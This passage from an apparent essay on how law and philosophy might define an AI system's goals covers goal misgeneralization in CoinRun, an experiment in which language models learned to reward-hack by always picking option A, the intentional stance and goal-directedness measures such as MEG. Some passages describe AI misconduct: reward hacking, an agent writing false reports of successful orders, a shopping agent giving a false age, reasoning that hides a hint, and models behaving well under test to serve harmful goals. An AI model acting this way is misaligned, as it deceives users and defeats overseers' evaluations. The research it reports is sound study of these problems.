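A model's *training objective* is the quantity that its training raises or lowers, such as a score for correct answers. Developers can't identify a model's goal just by looking up this objective, because two goals can earn the same reward throughout training and lead to different behaviour later. Researchers use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

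The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and collects a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The researchers then moved it to random places. The trained program generally ignored the coin and ran skilfully to the end of the level. The coin still had some effect on its behaviour, since the program missed it less often than one that couldn't detect coins would have.

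Later experiments with CoinRun show that a success rate can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained program got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline program got it in 55.50%. The trained program may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a remedy. When coins appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the program learned to collect them wherever they were. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also reports that some training methods prevent the problem in other simple games.

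In CoinRun, the program was always rewarded for getting the coin. If goals are defined by origin, getting the coin is therefore its goal and running past the coin is a malfunction, whereas if they are defined by behaviour, its goal is to reach the end of the level. The program resembles Wright's plankton, which follow the light even when doing so no longer brings the usual benefit. Millikan may be right that goal-directed behaviour is a reliable sign that a system has *some* function, but here the behaviour suggests the wrong function.

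Some simple mathematics explains why a reward can leave the choice between goals open. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, consider a model that behaves like a mixture of fixed policies. Policy *i* has weight *wᵢ*, the probability that the model uses it, and earns an average reward of *rᵢ* in training. Training raises the total:

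J = Σ wᵢ × rᵢ

In this idealised case, the weight of every policy with less than the best reward provably shrinks towards zero. But if two policies tie for the best reward, the one that starts with the larger weight keeps growing relative to the other. "Get the coin" and "run to the end" would tie in this way, and which one won would depend on what the model was already more likely to do.

The same thing can happen to language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 school maths problems, rewritten as multiple-choice questions. In one version of the training, the correct answer was always option A. Only correct answers were rewarded, but a model could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by choosing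 A. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions.

Many of the models had learned to choose A. Llama 3.1-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, chose A 94% of the time, up from 26%, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, barely better than guessing. Others, including the larger Qwen2.5 models, mostly kept solving the problems. Size alone did not explain the difference, so a developer could not safely predict from the reward what a new model would learn.

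The models could still do some of the maths. In one 3-billion-parameter model, a second AI system that checked the answers found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice in about 66% of cases, while a simpler check, which looked for the right number in the reasoning, found this in 19%. The preference for A could also affect answers to unrelated questions. On a prompt that offered a harmful option and honest work, the most affected model chose the harmful option 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. A further 200 training steps with shuffled answers removed the preference in some models but not all.

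It is doubtful that choosing A counts as a goal, because picking a letter requires no persistence, whereas the CoinRun program has to get past enemies to reach the end of a level. Mishra and colleagues also deliberately made the training ambiguous. Still, their experiment shows that a correct reward, correctly applied, can teach a language model something its trainers did not want.

Ordinary training can contain similar ambiguities by accident. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a system trained on a human engineer's verdicts to judge whether code is correct. It might learn to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would think. The difference would show only on code that the engineer misjudges.

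### Whose goal a shopping agent has

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for the cheapest running shoes in a certain size. The developer has instructed the agent to prefer shops that pay a commission. Earlier, training rewarded the underlying language model whenever human raters approved of its answers. If the cheapest shoes are in a shop that pays no commission, these three sources of goals conflict.

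Wright's formula gives no single answer, since the agent is in service both because it earns money for the developer and because it finds things that users want. Millikan's derived functions work a little better. If the agent's general function is to carry out requests, each request gives its searches a more specific function, here finding those shoes. But the developer's instruction gives the same searches another function, and her rough definition has no rule for ranking the two.

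The causal test at least makes it possible to study the conflict by experiment. A tester can change the commission while keeping the request and the prices the same, and see whether the agent chooses another shop. The tester can then change the user's price limit. Both experiments are easy to run because requests and instructions are only text. Testing the influence of the training objective is much harder because it requires retraining the model with different rewards, which usually only the developer can do.

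The agent might also follow none of the three sources faithfully. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that training on human feedback may reward appearing correct instead of completing the task, and that over many actions even a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can have many effects before anyone notices. A shopping agent trained this way might learn to write convincing reports of successful orders, whether or not the orders went through.

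A shopping agent that served its user perfectly would raise a different difficulty. Kenton and colleagues admit that their method wrongly treats a human and a robot as a single agent when they share exactly the same goal. In the Amazon case, the appeals court reached a somewhat similar result through legal reasoning when it treated the login as the user's act.

### Back to people

A machine's goal can generally be traced to a person. The thermostat's goal comes from its designer, the wipers' function from the car manufacturer, and a training objective from whoever chose the rewards. This partly answers Scherer's objection, because the definition requires intent only in people, and courts have long experience with that. The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea in its term "intended purpose", the use that a system's provider intends. Millikan would trace the goal back further, since she holds that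 human intentions have proper functions of their own, but a court would have no reason to do so.

But this definition is a poor way to distinguish AI systems from other artefacts, because people make all artefacts for some purpose. It also misses goals that nobody chose. The trainers of the CoinRun program wanted it to get the coin, and they would have entered that as its goal on a form. If regulators accepted the developer's purpose as the system's goal, a developer could honestly declare a harmless goal for a system that pursues a dangerous one.

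## Goals as the best way to predict behaviour

A developer's stated purpose does not always show what a system will do. Another group of definitions therefore attributes a goal to a system to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour. By this standard, the goal of the CoinRun program is to reach the end of the level, because anyone who expects it to run there will be right more often than someone who expects it to look for the coin. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Computer scientists have since turned it into formulas that measure how goal-directed a system is.

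### The intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways to predict the next move of a chess computer:

- From the *physical stance*, an observer works out the move from the state of the hardware and the laws of nature. This would work in principle but would take far too long.
- From the *design stance*, the observer assumes that the computer works as designed and follows the instructions in its program.
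- From the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the computer as a rational agent, works out the best move given its goals and information, and expects it to make that move.

Dennett thought the best chess computers of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A human opponent could still anticipate many of their moves by assuming they would play well. People predict animals in the same way. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we expect it to go for the cheese without needing to know anything about its brain.

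The name "intentional stance" may mislead lawyers, because Dennett used "intentional" for any explanation in terms of beliefs, desires, hopes and the like, which he distinguished from the narrower sense of what someone intends to do. He also wrote that people successfully treat chess computers this way regardless of what the computers are made of, where they came from, or whether they are conscious or self-conscious. The definition therefore meets Scherer's demand for a notion of "goal" without intent or self-awareness. It also avoids a problem with definitions based on origin, because an accidental double of a shopping agent would have the same goals as the original, and a model would keep its goals even if its training records disappeared.

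Dennett's claims about the intentional stance became bolder over time. In 1971 he claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to chess computers helps to explain and predict what they do, not that they really have them. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argued that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably and extensively predictable in this way. On this view, whether a system has a belief is an objective matter, but an observer can find out only by adopting the stance and checking how accurate the predictions are.

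This makes the definition very broad. Dennett applied the intentional stance to thermostats, to clams that stay shut while they "believe" there is danger, and to apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. He also applied it to lightning, after an electrician told him that it always wants to find the best way to ground. If the stance only has to be useful to somebody, a law based on the definition would cover much more than AI.

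*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter version, the "unity condition", under which talk of goals is justified if it unites behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many signals, and no single chemical process covers exactly those cases. A thermostat and the stamping machine both fail the condition because one simple mechanism explains everything each of them does. The shopping agent probably meets it. The chess program is harder to classify, since a single search procedure produces all its moves.

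### The triviality objection

Prediction is a poor test of goals because, mathematically, every behaviour fits some goal. For any machine, one can define a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the machine does and 0 to everything else, and the machine will maximise it. By this test, the stamping machine has the goal of coming down at fixed intervals, and an umbrella has the goal of standing in the corner.

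*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives similar examples. A rock could have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. A utility function that gives every outcome zero also fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

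*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves a general version for systems that receive inputs and produce outputs in steps, possibly at random. An observer may attribute a goal and a belief about its surroundings to such a system if the system's behaviour would give the best possible chance of reaching the goal if the belief were true. The paper shows that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. It also shows that the systems such an interpretation can specify uniquely are exactly the deterministic ones, which involve no chance. So the stamping machine, which does the same thing every time, fits a description in terms of goals and beliefs better than a program that sometimes acts at random.

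McGregor and colleagues don't regard this as a defect. They study what it means to treat a thermostat *as if* it were an agent, and leave open whether a true agent needs something more, which a legislator would have to decide. The result is a mathematical form of Scherer's objection, in which his stamping machine has a goal because someone can write down a utility function for it, rather than because someone can state its end in words.

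One way to avoid triviality is to penalise complicated goals, so that a utility function that merely lists a machine's movements counts for little. Another is to consider only goals that concern outcomes in the world, not the machine's own actions. A third, which *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs (2022)* suggests, is to check whether the way a system physically changes is consistent with its having certain beliefs and acting on them as well as possible. This requires information about the system's internals as well as its behaviour.

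### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, penalised complexity by comparing two kinds of description. A *device* description gives the system's response to each input. An *agent* description gives a goal and predicts the actions that would best achieve it, with some allowance for mistakes. If the observer initially considers the two equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is:

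P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the average probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions, and D is the average under the device descriptions. In the most general version, shorter descriptions have more weight.

A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and the goal of reaching the ground doesn't. The thermostat is on a "knife edge", because the mechanical description "heat when it is cold" and the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues contrast the thermostat with a neural network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network can play well without looking ahead, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. The stamping machine is a device, because "come down every two seconds"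 predicts everything it does.

One test of the method used a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent description by about 940 to one. They also favoured the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, so a system can have a goal even if it is bad at reaching it.

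The results depended on which descriptions were available. The only goals considered were the four balloons, and the devices could react only to the square in front of them and their own last move. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device. It might have been classified as an agent if the list of goals had included patrolling the walls.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

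*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. The paper's main example is another mouse looking for cheese, but this one can see where the cheese is and doesn't slip.

The calculation starts from a causal model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The mouse's model has three variables:

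- S, the position of the cheese, which is left or right with equal probability
- D, the direction in which the mouse moves
- T, whether the mouse gets the cheese

S affects D because the mouse sees the cheese, and S and D together determine T. The observer then proposes a goal as a utility function, such as +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

The next step is to work out what behaviour the goal predicts. Real animals and machines make mistakes, so predicting perfect behaviour would be too strict. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success, measured as average utility, that some policy could achieve. For each level, they take the policy that has the most *entropy*, a standard measure of unpredictability, among those that achieve it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and how well it does.

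Suppose the mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time. The most random policy with that success rate is to go towards the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side it is on. The mouse could also reach 80% by always succeeding when the cheese is on the right and only 60% of the time when it is on the left, but predicting this would add an assumption about a preferred side. The goal therefore predicts a family of policies, one for each probability *q* of going towards the cheese.

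MEG is the score of whichever policy in the family best predicts the actual behaviour:

MEG(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ ( log π*(D | Pa) − log(1/n) ) ]

In this formula:

- π is the system's actual policy, and E_π is the average over the situations and actions that it produces
- π* is a policy from the family
- D is a decision, and Pa stands for its direct causes in the model, such as the position of the cheese
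- n is the number of options for the decision
- the sum covers all the decisions in the model

The term log(1/n) is the score for guessing at random. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. Learning the answer to a yes-or-no question that one could otherwise only guess is worth ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

### The score of the mouse

For a mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, the score of each policy in the family is:

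0.8 × ln q + 0.2 × ln(1 − q) − ln 0.5

If *q* is 0.5, the policy is pure guesswork and the score is 0. If *q* is 0.9, the score is 0.15, because the policy is too confident and loses heavily when the mouse goes the wrong way. The best choice is 0.8:

MEG = 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the best *q* is 1. The prediction is then perfect, and MEG is 0 + 0.69 = 0.69. MEG is 0 for a mouse that moves at random.

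A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because the family includes policies that do worse than chance and one of them predicts this mouse perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving it a negative score instead. Regulators may be better off keeping the positive score, because a system that reliably brings about the opposite of what its user asked for still has a goal.

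### What the mathematics guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has three properties.

1. *The scale of the utility function doesn't matter.* Doubling every utility, or adding 10 to each, leaves the score unchanged. Each level of success on the old scale corresponds to one on the new scale, so the family of most random policies stays the same.
2. *The score has limits.* It is never below 0, because random guessing always belongs to the family. It is never above the sum of ln n over all the decisions, because no prediction can be better than certain. A system that acts completely at random scores 0. A system reaches the maximum if its policy is the only one that achieves the best possible result, or the only one that achieves the worst.
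3. *A system has no goal-directedness towards something it cannot affect.* If nothing the system does changes the utility, every policy achieves the same result. The most random of them is guessing, so the score is 0.

The maximum score depends on the number of decisions, which makes different machines hard to compare. A thermostat that switches the heating on or off once a minute makes 1,440 two-way decisions a day and could score up to 998 nats. A chess program that makes 40 moves, with 30 options each time, could score at most 136. The thermostat's maximum is about seven times higher because it makes more decisions, not because it is more goal-directed. A law that set a threshold would need to correct for the length of the task, for example by dividing each score by the maximum possible for that task.

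Another theorem covers systems whose decisions can affect a final outcome only through some intermediate result. Such a system scores at least as high for the intermediate result as for the final outcome, if the observer may choose the best-fitting utility function in each case. For example, a shopping agent might give a false age in a shop where the answer affects the sale only through what the seller believes. The agent is then at least as goal-directed towards the seller's belief as towards the sale. The test developed by Kenton and colleagues classified the deception as a mere means, but MEG does not distinguish it from a goal.

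MacDermott and colleagues calculated MEG for programs that moved around a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge. A program that always took the best route to a single goal square scored 37.8. When the researchers extended the goal to a strip four squares long, a program that took the best route scored only 18.9. More policies succeed when a goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the program is goal-directed. When the researchers instead searched for the utility function that best fitted the program's behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the program always headed for the nearest part of the strip, which was a narrower goal than the one they had set.

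### The score of the stamping machine

The MEG score of Scherer's stamping machine depends on how the observer models it. If the observer models it as having only one possible action, its maximum score is ln 1 = 0, so it has no goal. But the observer could instead give it two options, "stamp" and "do not stamp", with a utility of 1 for stamping and 0 for not stamping. The machine always stamps, which is the only optimal policy, so it gets the maximum score of ln 2, or about 0.69, the same as a mouse that always finds the cheese.

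Changing the circumstances in the model produces further scores:

| Options | Is there a metal sheet? | Utility | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamp | Always | 1 for a stamped sheet | 0 |
| Stamp or do not stamp | Always | 1 for a stamped sheet | 0.69 |
| Stamp or do not stamp | Half the time | 1 for a stamped sheet | 0.35 |
| Stamp or do not stamp | Half the time | 1 for a stamped sheet, −1 for stamping nothing | 0 |

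In the third row, the goal predicts what the machine does when there is a sheet but not when there is none, because both options are then worth 0. In the fourth row, a machine with the goal would stop when the sheet was missing, but the real machine doesn't, so the goal predicts its behaviour no better than guessing. A press with a sensor that stamped only when there was a sheet would score 0.69 in this last model.

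The fourth row gives the better reason for denying that the press has a goal, because it includes a situation in which the goal would require different behaviour, as the feedback test did when someone moved the sheet aside. The first row isn't correct merely because the press can't do anything except stamp. A deterministic chess program can't make any move except the one it calculates either, and nobody would model it as having only one option in each position.

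MacDermott and colleagues admit that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score for its own actions, which is the triviality objection again, so they consider it pointless to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. A better variable for the shopping agent would be the orders that shops receive. The model should also include the user's request, since an agent that buys shoes for one user and a kettle for another appears to have no consistent goal if the observer ignores what each user asked for.

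A system's MEG score may also be misleadingly low if the system pursues an outcome that nobody thought to measure. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as the *evidence* of goals that certain variables provide, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goals. The score also applies only to the situations in which the observer measured it, so a score from CoinRun's training levels could not distinguish the two possible goals.

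### Mice, black holes and cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise MEG and similar measures with variations on the mouse example.

In one, the grid contains no cheese. Since no policy leads to cheese, all of them are equally good, and a mouse searching hard gets the same score as one wandering about. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it counts any agent as goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. This seems wrong, as the third property gives both mice a score of 0. They reply that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get here, so a 0 doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. That is true, but it makes the measure uninformative rather than permissive. An experimenter can deal with this case in the same way as the cat at the empty mousehole, by putting some cheese in the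 grid.

In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so random movement is a perfect way to "collect" the black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard think the third property may exclude this goal, but only if the model represents the mouse's choices as having no effect on the utility. They say the answer is less clear if the model includes different final states that happen to have the same utility. In the formula, the score is still 0 as long as the utilities are equal. The score would change if the utility also depended on how soon the mouse arrived, but that would be a different goal.

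Their argument about *granularity* is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, some protein, or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. In general, the observer has to distinguish a goal with several conditions from one that adds another condition to them. Experiments can answer some of these questions, for example by offering the mouse a different cheese, but there is always a further condition that nobody has tested. Vague words add to the problem. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse with the goal of obtaining cheese would be satisfied with the legal rights to it.

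When a shopping agent buys shoes, its goal might be a confirmed order, a completed payment, legal ownership of the shoes, or their delivery. These nearly always occur together, so the agent's ordinary behaviour fits all four descriptions. A court would have to choose between them if the shop confirmed an order and went bankrupt before sending the shoes.

The last variation has two mice, each of which can smell the cheese and see what the other decides. If they compete, each mouse's decision depends on the other's, and the arrows in the causal model form a loop, which the method doesn't allow. Game theory has techniques for such cases, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer might treat the second mouse as part of the first one's surroundings, as long as the second mouse's habits don't change. This fails if the first mouse runs away from the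 cheese as a bluff. Shopping agents that bargain with sellers' software would raise the same difficulty.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these cases that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They think a score shows only how well a particular model fits a system. They also reject attempts to find goals by probing a model's internal states, and recommend watching systems in realistic simulations that include other agents. But the examples don't all support such a strong conclusion. The two mice show that a calculation can be too difficult, not that there is nothing to calculate, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that failing to measure something doesn't prove it is absent. They also accept the measures as useful tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

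### Frames of reference

Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agency in general, which they define as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They start from four conditions that a system must meet to have agency, and argue that each depends on a choice by the observer:

- *It must have a boundary.* The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
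- *It must be the source of its own actions.* A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall that falls down was hit by a wrecking ball. Whether a causal model identifies a system as the source depends on which variables the model contains.
- *It must have a goal.* Since any behaviour fits some goal, the observer needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones.
- *It must adapt.* A policy that responds differently to different inputs looks adaptive, but it looks fixed to someone who notes that it always gives the same response to the same input.

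Abel and colleagues call a set of these choices a *reference frame*. A thermostat can be an agent in one frame and not in another. They consider the choice arbitrary and think any science of agency will have to take frames into account. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't give a formal proof or a precise definition of a frame.

The boundary matters most for the shopping agent. An observer could draw it around the language model alone, the model together with the developer's instructions, or a larger system that includes the user's account. With the narrowest boundary, the instruction to prefer shops that pay a commission comes from outside the agent, whereas with a wider one, earning commissions can be a goal of the agent itself. The parties to a lawsuit would therefore have good reason to prefer different boundaries.

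### Measuring whether a system tries

A low score can mean that a system isn't pursuing the goal or that it isn't able to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a system's results with what it could achieve if it used all its abilities:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result)

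A score of 1 means the system uses its abilities fully, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Suppose a system has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average of 15 cm, the system's measuring skills should allow 17 cm, and it reaches 16.5 cm. It has gained 1.5 cm over chance out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75. A clumsy system can still score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has, so Schuett's self-driving car could be fully goal-directed despite failing to recognise pedestrians. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this approach could, in theory, handle some of their odd cases.

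Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. The models worked in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10% of the block's height. There were four main tasks:

- build the tallest tower from two blocks after measuring them
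- divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible
- plan two such towers and also build them, despite distracting text and actions that sometimes went wrong
- do all of this without being told the heights

Every model did each task 30 times for each number of blocks. To measure a model's capabilities, the researchers tested it on each part of the task separately, such as estimating the height of one block. They then ran 10,000 simulations to predict how well it would do on the whole task if it did each part just as accurately.

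Most models fell short of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without them, and its towers were not the best possible. For the Gemini models, the researchers also tested whether the longer text of the larger task caused the shortfall, and found that it usually explained little of it.

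Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed models. The models ranked similarly in all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of a model. Skill was less consistent across tasks. GPT-4o, for example, was nearly perfect at building towers to order, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

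These results partly answer the sceptics. If goal-directedness were only an observer's interpretation, it would be surprising for the models to rank similarly on different tasks. But all the tasks involved blocks, and Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in many fields. They also assume that a model tries harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model held back on the small tasks, the method would underestimate its abilities and give it too high a score for goal-directedness.

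The method doesn't solve the triviality problem, because the researchers choose the goal in advance and measure only how fully a model pursues it. The formula gives zero divided by zero for a stamping machine with one possible action, and 1 for a stamping machine with two options and a reward for stamping. The score also can't show why a model falls short. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to give short answers and finish quickly, in which case taking few measurements might serve another goal. Similarly, a shopping agent that stops comparing prices after two shops might be making little effort, or it might be earning a commission.

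A later experiment shows that a goal can predict most of a system's behaviour but not all of it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a certain square in a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid didn't significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the square every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

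"Reach the square" is still an excellent prediction, since the model got there in 98.9% of these runs. It is unclear whether picking up keys was also a weak goal or just a habit. Arghal and colleagues argue that researchers should examine the model's internal states as well as test its behaviour. They also point out that a system with harmful goals might behave well during a test to serve those goals.

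### Whether dependence on a model is a flaw

Observers can agree on a measurement that depends on their choices, as long as they make the same ones. A train passenger is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, but people who agree on what to measure speed against get the same answer. Similarly, two observers who use the same variables and utility function will calculate the same MEG score, and the first property ensures that they needn't even agree on the scale of the utilities.

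The comparison with speed is imperfect because physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and no such rules exist for goals. Someone who knows that the stamping machine scores 0.69 in one model must still calculate its score in another from scratch. A speed limit also has a natural frame, the road, whereas it is much less obvious which variables to choose for a shopping agent.

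Another worry is that goals might disappear as the observer learns more. An engineer who could trace every step of a chess program would not need the intentional stance to predict it. If goals are only a convenience for people who know too little, a company could argue that its system has no goals because its engineers understand it completely. Dennett considered a similar observer, a Martian who predicts human affairs by tracking every particle. In a passage that appears in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he argues that human behaviour has patterns that survive many physical disturbances and that no one could explain without the intentional stance. The Martian would predict each event correctly but would not see why so many different paths lead to the same result. If Dennett is right, the pattern exists whether or not a particular observer needs it, so the engineers' complete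 understanding would not show that the system has no goals.

A score that depends on a model can therefore still be used for legal purposes, but a company that chooses the model could pick variables that produce a low score. A regulator could prevent this by specifying which outcomes to measure, such as money spent, accounts opened or attempts to avoid being switched off, and in which situations to measure them. A high score for one of these outcomes would be good evidence that the system pursues it, while a low score would be much weaker evidence that it does not. The same approach could help to identify the "implicit objectives" that the EU's AI Act mentions, since nobody has written these down.

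A liability case is harder because MEG is an average over many situations, and one purchase with a false age gives very little to average. As with the feedback test, investigators would need a copy of the agent, this time to test how well the goal "make the seller believe that the user is an adult" predicts its answers. MacDermott and colleagues point out that calculating MEG requires being able to try out different policies in the system's environment, so a log of past purchases would not be enough. Even with full access, two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every situation the investigators try will predict that behaviour equally well.

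## Goals as states inside the system

Two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every test may still differ inside the machine. Some philosophers and computer scientists therefore hold that a system has a goal only if something inside it represents a target and helps to cause its behaviour. A thermostat's dial is a simple example, because its position represents a temperature and controls when the heating comes on.

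### Belief and desire

The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines two kinds of internal state by the roles they play:

- A *belief* is a representation of what things are like.
- A *desire* is a representation of a target state to be achieved, or a ranking of such states, or an assignment of utilities to them.

Neither definition mentions consciousness, feelings or self-awareness, so a machine could meet both without having any of them.

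The state must also make a difference to what the system does. List has a test for this, which he uses to decide whether an agent controls its actions. An internal state is the *difference-making cause* of an action if two statements are true:

1. Without the state, the system would not perform the action.
2. With the state, it would also perform the action in other, similar circumstances.

Suppose a room is at 19 degrees and the thermostat's dial is at 20, so the heating is on. The heating would be off if the dial were at 15. It would also be on in a similar room at 18 degrees with the dial at 20. The position of the dial therefore passes the test, but the colour of the casing would not.

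List builds on Dennett's intentional stance but changes its role. If an observer can explain a system well by treating it as an agent, List takes this as evidence that it is one, in the way that a driving licence is evidence of the ability to drive but isn't the ability itself. Descriptions of a chess program's calculations and of its goals can both be true, just as a computer both passes electricity through chips and runs a word processor.

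Some critics doubt that language models have stable internal states of this kind. They call the models "stochastic parrots" that only produce text that statistically fits the input. List replies that an accurate picture of the world helps a system to predict text, so training for prediction may produce states that work as beliefs. He considers this largely an empirical question, and mentions research that found parts of language models that track places and dates. But this is better evidence for beliefs than for desires, because a system can represent the world accurately without representing a goal.

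### Goals in plain English

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, compare the main philosophical theories of belief and desire and ask which would apply to AI systems. The least demanding theories define belief and desire only by how a system tends to act. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker holds that people desire an outcome if they tend to act in ways that would produce it if their beliefs were true. His definition is close to defining goals by persistence or by prediction, and it requires no particular internal structure.

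*Representationalism* does require one. In Jerry Fodor's version, a theory describes beliefs and desires if the states it describes meet three conditions:

1. They have content, so it makes sense to ask whether they are true or fulfilled.
2. They have causal powers.
3. Common-sense generalisations about beliefs and desires are largely true of them. One such generalisation is that people who want something usually do what they believe will get it.

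Fodor's conditions don't mention consciousness either. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply them to *language agents*, programs that combine a language model with files where they record their observations, plans and goals as ordinary sentences. Their main example is a group of agents that researchers built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program gave the language model this goal and a summary of important memories, and the model wrote a plan. The agent then met every resident, invited them all and asked what activities they would like.

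The sentence about the party has content, it helped cause the agent's behaviour, and the agent did roughly what common sense would predict of someone who wanted to hold a party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that language agents' "language of thought is English", and they conclude that these agents have beliefs and desires according to most leading theories.

The shopping agent works in a similar way. If its files contain the sentence "Buy running shoes for under $100", an investigator can replace "running shoes" with "a kettle" and see whether the agent buys a kettle. This should appeal to lawyers because the goal is written in English that anyone can read. If the agent gave a false age and its plan included a line about convincing the seller that the user is an adult, that line would be good evidence that deception was one of its goals at that moment.

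Failing to find a written goal would prove much less than finding one. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes experiments in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a question. The models often switched to the hinted answer, but their written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30% of cases. Tendencies that a model acquired in training may not appear in any file.

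### Looking inside the four machines

The definition sorts the test machines by what is inside them:

| Machine | State that represents a target | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Stamping machine | None, only a timer | There is no target to change |
| Thermostat | The position of the dial | Holds the room at another temperature |
| Chess program | The rule that scores positions | Plays to lose if someone reverses the scores |
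| Shopping agent | The written request, and perhaps states in the language model | Buys something else if the request changes |

The stamping machine has no goal because its timer sets a rhythm and doesn't represent a result. If the machine had a counter that stopped it after 500 strokes, the stored number would be a target, but for strokes rather than stamped sheets.

The thermostat appears to meet List's definition of a desire, but Fodor's third condition gives a reason to exclude it. A person who wants a warm room and finds that the heating is broken will look for a blanket or another heater, and hardly any generalisation of this kind is true of a thermostat. This makes the third condition useful to a legislator, although it is the vaguest of the three.

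A chess program that searches through moves has a scoring rule that ranks possible positions, and List's definition counts such a ranking as one form of desire. A neural network that plays without looking ahead is harder to judge. It may have no separate part that ranks positions, and only an experiment could show whether anything in it represents winning. The CoinRun program is hard to judge for the same reason. A law that required an identifiable representation of a goal would exempt both systems until someone found one, however persistently the systems pursued a result.

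### Stricter theories

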